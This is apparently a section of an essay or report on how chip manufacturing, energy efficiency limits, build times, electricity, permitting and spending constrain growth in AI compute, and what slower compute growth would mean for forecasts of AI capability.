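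One test of AI agents found steeply diminishing returns. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 percent. The result comes from a single run. The agents' cost included their thinking and their experiments, so it doesn't show whether they ran out of compute or ideas.

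A good trial would also have to distinguish a shortage of compute from crowding. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in a report described in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that researchers can divide their work among only so many people or machines, and that standard models ignore this limit. Some teams should therefore get 100 times as much of both labor and compute. If they progress far faster than teams given only the extra labor, compute was the bottleneck. If they do hardly any better, more chips would not have helped, and the work was probably too hard to divide.

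## How far and how fast hardware can still improve

Transistors now improve slowly, but AI chips have kept getting much better because designers found more productive ways to use the transistors. AI companies have also increased their computing power by buying more chips each year. All these sources of growth have limits, and AI researchers could push some back more easily than others.

### Manufacturing in late 2026

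TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Its newest manufacturing process is N2, or "2-nanometer", a label that no longer corresponds to any measurement on the chip. According to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), mass production began in the last quarter of 2025, and five N2 factories were due to start ramping up in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists the next processes.

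| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Density | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | N2P, an improved N2 | 7–10% higher | 15–20% lower |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 20% higher | 25–30% lower |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 6% higher | Not published |

TSMC calls A14 a full generation beyond N2. A14's 20 percent gain in density took almost three years, a rate that doubles density about once a decade. Moore's Law would require a doubling every two years if chips stayed the same size. Energy efficiency improves a little faster than density. A14 cuts power by 25 to 30 percent, which lets a chip do 33 to 43 percent more work with the same energy, or 11 to 14 percent more each year.

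Cost per transistor has nearly stopped falling. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of chip manufacturing, estimates that it fell by 38 percent between the 12- and 7-nanometer processes, by 16 percent from 7 to 5, and by only 4 percent from 5 to 3. TSMC also plans to raise its prices by 10 percent in 2027, even for older processes (Sohail 2026, *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*). An increase of that size would more than cancel the 4 percent drop.

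Denser transistors also speed up AI less than they speed up arithmetic. *Defying Moore* considers a language model that spends 64 percent of its running time on arithmetic, 26 percent waiting for data from memory, and 10 percent on other delays. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometers makes the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and shortens the other delays by a factor of about 2.6, but does nothing for memory. The total speedup is

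1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9,

compared with the eightfold gain that people traditionally expected from three generations. Even infinitely fast arithmetic and no other delays would give a speedup of only 1/0.26, or just under 4.

### Where the gains in AI chips came from

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years up to 2025, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows roughly 130-fold in ten years, and memory size and bandwidth grow eightfold. The gap matters for running large numbers of AI researchers because a chip generating text often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

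Some of the gains in arithmetic came from using shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers is far smaller than one that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, and neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. According to Nvidia's breakdown of a thousandfold improvement over ten years, reported by the chip analyst Dylan Patel (2024), shorter numbers contributed up to 16-fold and better manufacturing only 2.5-fold. That leaves about 25-fold for everything else, such as circuits built specially for multiplying matrices.

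Designers can't shorten numbers much further. Going from 4-bit numbers to single bits takes only two more halvings, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the trend will continue. They also calculate that speed comparisons that mix number formats make progress look nearly twice as fast as it was. The latest halving, from 8 bits to 4, was still valuable. In a test by Nvidia, 512 Blackwell Ultra chips using 4-bit numbers trained a model 1.9 times as fast as 512 ordinary Blackwell chips using 8-bit numbers.

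Another gain, available only once, came from removing circuits that AI doesn't need. Nvidia's B300 does over 50 percent more 4-bit arithmetic than the B200, and SemiAnalysis says Nvidia made room for this by removing many of the 64-bit units that scientists use for simulations. The manufacturing process stayed the same, as SemiAnalysis notes elsewhere, and so did the memory bandwidth.

Packaging has more room to improve. Lithography machines can print only a limited area at a time, called a reticle, so manufacturers join several pieces of silicon in one package. TSMC (2026) now makes packages with an area of 5.5 reticles and plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, enough for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. A 40-reticle version, planned for 2029, would cover about half of a standard silicon wafer.

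A bigger package contains more computing power, but buyers still have to pay for all the silicon in it. The main saving is in the energy used to move data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites figures showing that sending one bit off a chip takes roughly 7 to 70 times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation.

Designers can still get a large gain by combining such methods. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports early tests in which Nvidia's Rubin system ran a language model with five times the performance per dollar of its Blackwell predecessor, although the number of transistors per chip rose only 1.6-fold. The tests covered one model on engineering samples, but they are a good reason not to predict the future of AI chips from transistor density alone.

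### The distance to the physical limits

Computation turns electrical energy into heat, and physics sets a minimum. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An H100 draws 700 watts and does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes 7 × 10^−13 joules. That is 240 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The possible improvement is smaller than that, because an operation has to erase many bits and a transistor working at the limit would be too unreliable to use.

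Ho and colleagues estimated how far chips of the present kind could go. They considered 4-bit arithmetic and added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires that connect them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch during one operation. Each switch also charges a wire of length L, where C is the capacitance per meter and V is the voltage. If each quantity is set to the middle of its plausible range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors need about 5 × 10^−17 joules and the wires about 6 × 10^−17 joules. A simulation over the full ranges gives a higher typical total, 2.1 × 10^−16 joules, because in most combinations either the transistor energy or the wire energy is well above its middle value.

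Energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, or 3.4 × 10^−15 joules. This is about 1/207 of what the H100 uses per operation. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in each direction, so energy efficiency could still improve somewhere around 40- to 1,000-fold.

If a 4-bit operation erased 30 bits, its thermodynamic minimum under Landauer's limit would be 9 × 10^−20 joules, about 2,500 times less than the estimate for present technology and about half a million times less than the H100 uses. Closing the 2,500-fold gap would take a different kind of hardware. Circuits that recover their energy instead of turning it into heat could in principle use even less, since Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information.

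A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for speed and power imply that energy efficiency at 16 bits has doubled about every 1.6 years. At that pace, chips would reach the limit of 207 times the efficiency of the H100, which came out in 2022, in the mid-2030s. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for 32-bit arithmetic, which would delay this to the early 2040s.

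Costs could fall further than energy use, because an H100 sold for $30,000 but uses only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became free, computing would cost about an eleventh as much. Combined with the 207-fold gain in energy efficiency, that would cut the cost by a factor of roughly 2,000. If price-performance improved by 49 percent a year and electricity prices stayed the same, this would take about 19 years.

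That is enough for a forecast of the next decade, but the speed-up argument assumes infinitely many doublings. If the difficulty is estimated from chip history, the first eight doublings take all but the last two weeks of the 42 months. Researchers limited to present technology could therefore see almost all of the predicted acceleration and end up with chips only a few hundred times better. The ultimate limits are much further off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a calculation that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months beyond 2250, and dismisses this limit as irrelevant to when advanced AI will arrive.

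### From a design to a running data center

Even when physics allows better chips, AI companies have to wait for them. The next table combines the 18-month design time in *Defying Moore* with estimates that Epoch AI published in 2025. The last column is a judgment about what faster thinking could change if robots did not also speed up the physical work.

| Step | Usual time | What faster thinking could shorten |
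|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | 18 months | Most of it, apart from making and testing the first chips |
| Taking delivery of chips | 6 months | Very little |
| Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years | Installation and fine-tuning, but not the wait for equipment |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years | Planning and fine-tuning more than construction |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years, or up to 3 for a very large one | Planning and scheduling |
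| Building a large power plant | 2–3 years | Planning, but little of the construction |

Equipment for a factory upgrade, mostly from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. SemiWiki quotes him as saying there are "no shortcuts". While the factory is working up to full output, engineers find out why chips fail and adjust the machines. AI could do the analysis much faster, but it would still have to wait for test wafers, and a wafer usually spends three months or more in a leading factory.

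The table lists usual times, but projects can go faster. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. It did so without superintelligence, so some of these waits come from ordinary priorities and budgets.

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait for an expansion. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025. At its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this to around 2035. Epoch AI adds up the waits for successive expansions because it expects investors to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Adding only one year per tenfold increase would delay the trillion-dollar mark by less than two years.

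This mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Epoch AI accepts that the added wait could be as short as four months per tenfold increase, and Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fast in 2026.

### What AI has done for chip design

Faster thinking would help most with chip design, and AI already does some of that work. The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges a chip's large blocks, such as memory. Its developers described it in *Nature* in 2021. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), their defense of the system, reports that Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in three further generations of its AI chip, the TPU, and in other processors.

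Outside researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. The chip designer Igor Markov published a critical review in 2024, and AlphaChip's developers replied that it relied on experiments that departed from standard machine-learning practice and from the method in *Nature*. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised) addresses part of this objection by also testing the trained version that Google released in 2024. On a chip with 532 large blocks, AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Simulated annealing also needed a fraction of the computing power. As of November 2025, the researchers knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* results.

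Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work, since a bad layout would be an expensive mistake. It is much weaker evidence that they beat the best alternative, and the independent tests suggest they may not.

AI has also designed smaller parts of chips. Nvidia reported in 2022 that AI-designed adders, the circuits that add numbers, were up to 25 percent smaller than equally fast adders from standard design software. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test changes to code, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also made one core computation in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, but this shortened the whole training run by only 1 percent. Improving a single circuit likewise has a smaller effect on the whole chip if the other parts stay the same.

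A better layout rearranges transistors that a factory can already make. It can shorten wires and save energy, but engineers have to repeat the work for each new chip, and the gains end once the layout is as good as possible. Improving the manufacturing process makes the transistors themselves better, which helps every chip made with that process. Engineers develop a new process by making and measuring test wafers, so AlphaChip's record in layout is weak evidence of how much AI could speed up this work.

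Chips can improve more through changes in which circuits they include than through changes in where those circuits are placed. *Defying Moore* calculates that a specialized AI chip made with the old 12-nanometer process could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometer processes. This result comes from modeling, but the B300 is a smaller-scale example of improvement through a design change. AI that was good at design could therefore improve chips substantially before it had any effect on manufacturing. But it would also use up the remaining design gains sooner, and further improvement would then depend on manufacturing.

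### Money, electricity and local consent

More spending can make up for slow progress in chips, but only for a while. If spending keeps growing about 1.7-fold a year, it will rise from about 1 percent of gross world product in 2026 to 10 percent in a little over four years. Investors and chip makers have already reacted with disbelief to a smaller sum, the $7 trillion that OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise in 2024. That is far below the $25 trillion that one economic model implies the world should invest in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI cites but calls dubious.

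TSMC's investment is growing more slowly than AI companies' demand. SemiWiki puts it at $52 to $56 billion for 2026, about a third more than in 2025. AI chip production can grow faster than total factory capacity by taking over capacity that phones and other products would have used, but that capacity is limited. According to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), TSMC has broken with its usual practice by adding capacity to its 3-nanometer process after reaching its original target. Its second factory in Arizona will not make 3-nanometer chips in volume until the second half of 2027.

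The same growth would require much more electricity. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 would draw about 10 gigawatts if they were all as efficient as H100s. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.55-fold, power use would grow about 1.6-fold a year and reach roughly 110 gigawatts after five years. That is more than a fifth of average US electricity use, not counting cooling and other equipment. The world could probably supply this much, but only by building power plants on a large scale.

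New power plants and data centers also need permission. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now. Local opposition may be harder to overcome. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that residents had helped block or delay by March 2025, most of which were only delayed. Faster engineers would not shorten these disputes, and rapid construction might well provoke more.

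*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the largest training runs can still grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs, probably within a decade. Over ten years, that is 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with 4.5-fold in the past. If price-performance kept improving by 49 percent a year, it would improve about 54-fold over the decade, and budgets would have to be multiplied by about 185 to make up the rest. The budget for a $300 million training run would then grow to about $55 billion, well below what AI companies together already spend in a year.

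### How slower growth would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown in computing power would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves only as fast as experiment compute allows. Slower growth in chips therefore has two effects: training runs grow more slowly, and so does software efficiency. They derive the rule

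future growth in time horizon = past growth in time horizon × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

If compute grows half as fast, AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) takes twice as long to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calculates that AI would go from 39-minute tasks to tasks of one working month in 4.8 years, after eight doublings of 218 days each. If compute grew half as fast, this would take 9.6 years.

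Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks 50 percent of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. It would reach 80 percent seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings they require come after the slowdown begins.

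Part of the model was checked on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose almost in a straight line with training compute, although it leveled off slightly at the top. If the leveling is real, the delays grow, and the ability to do even one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then reduces growth in the time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50.

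The most important assumption is that more research labor, human or AI, can't make up for a lack of experiments. The forecast can't be evidence against a software explosion, because this assumption already rules one out. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 also counts against strict proportionality between progress and training compute, because progress there probably sped up without faster growth in training compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes a more moderate view, in which limits on compute slow progress somewhat and companies partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. The 2033 date is best read as an estimate of the delay if AI contributes little to AI research.

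### What each argument can assume

The range of reasonable assumptions depends mostly on how long hardware must keep improving for an argument to hold. Epoch AI's delayed forecast implies that the value of OpenAI's computing power grows about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. With price-performance improving by 30 to 49 percent a year, computing power itself would grow 2- to 2.3-fold a year. If budgets stopped rising, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improved, and that rate could fall to around 10 percent a year if designers ran out of new ideas and had to rely on better manufacturing.

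| Argument | Hardware growth it can reasonably assume |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of when human-level AI arrives | 2- to 2.5-fold a year until about 2030, then 1.1- to 1.5-fold once budgets level off |
| A software explosion within a year | No growth needed, and at most about 2.5-fold from chips and data centers already on the way |
| AI that improves chip technology | 40- to 1,000-fold better energy efficiency than the H100 in total, with design gains arriving years before new manufacturing processes |
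| AI and robots that build more factories | Little extra output for the first two to five years, unless robots build much faster than people |
| Hanson's economy of copied minds, with computer prices halving every two years | About 20 years of halving with present technology |
| Skepticism based on the end of Moore's Law | A large slowdown after 2030, but not a halt |

Cunningham and colleagues add that shortages of capital or power, or slow growth in the wider economy, could constrain computing power. Any of these could push its growth below the ranges in the table. AI could also push growth above those ranges by making the economy grow much faster, but using this as a premise in an argument for an intelligence explosion means assuming part of the conclusion.
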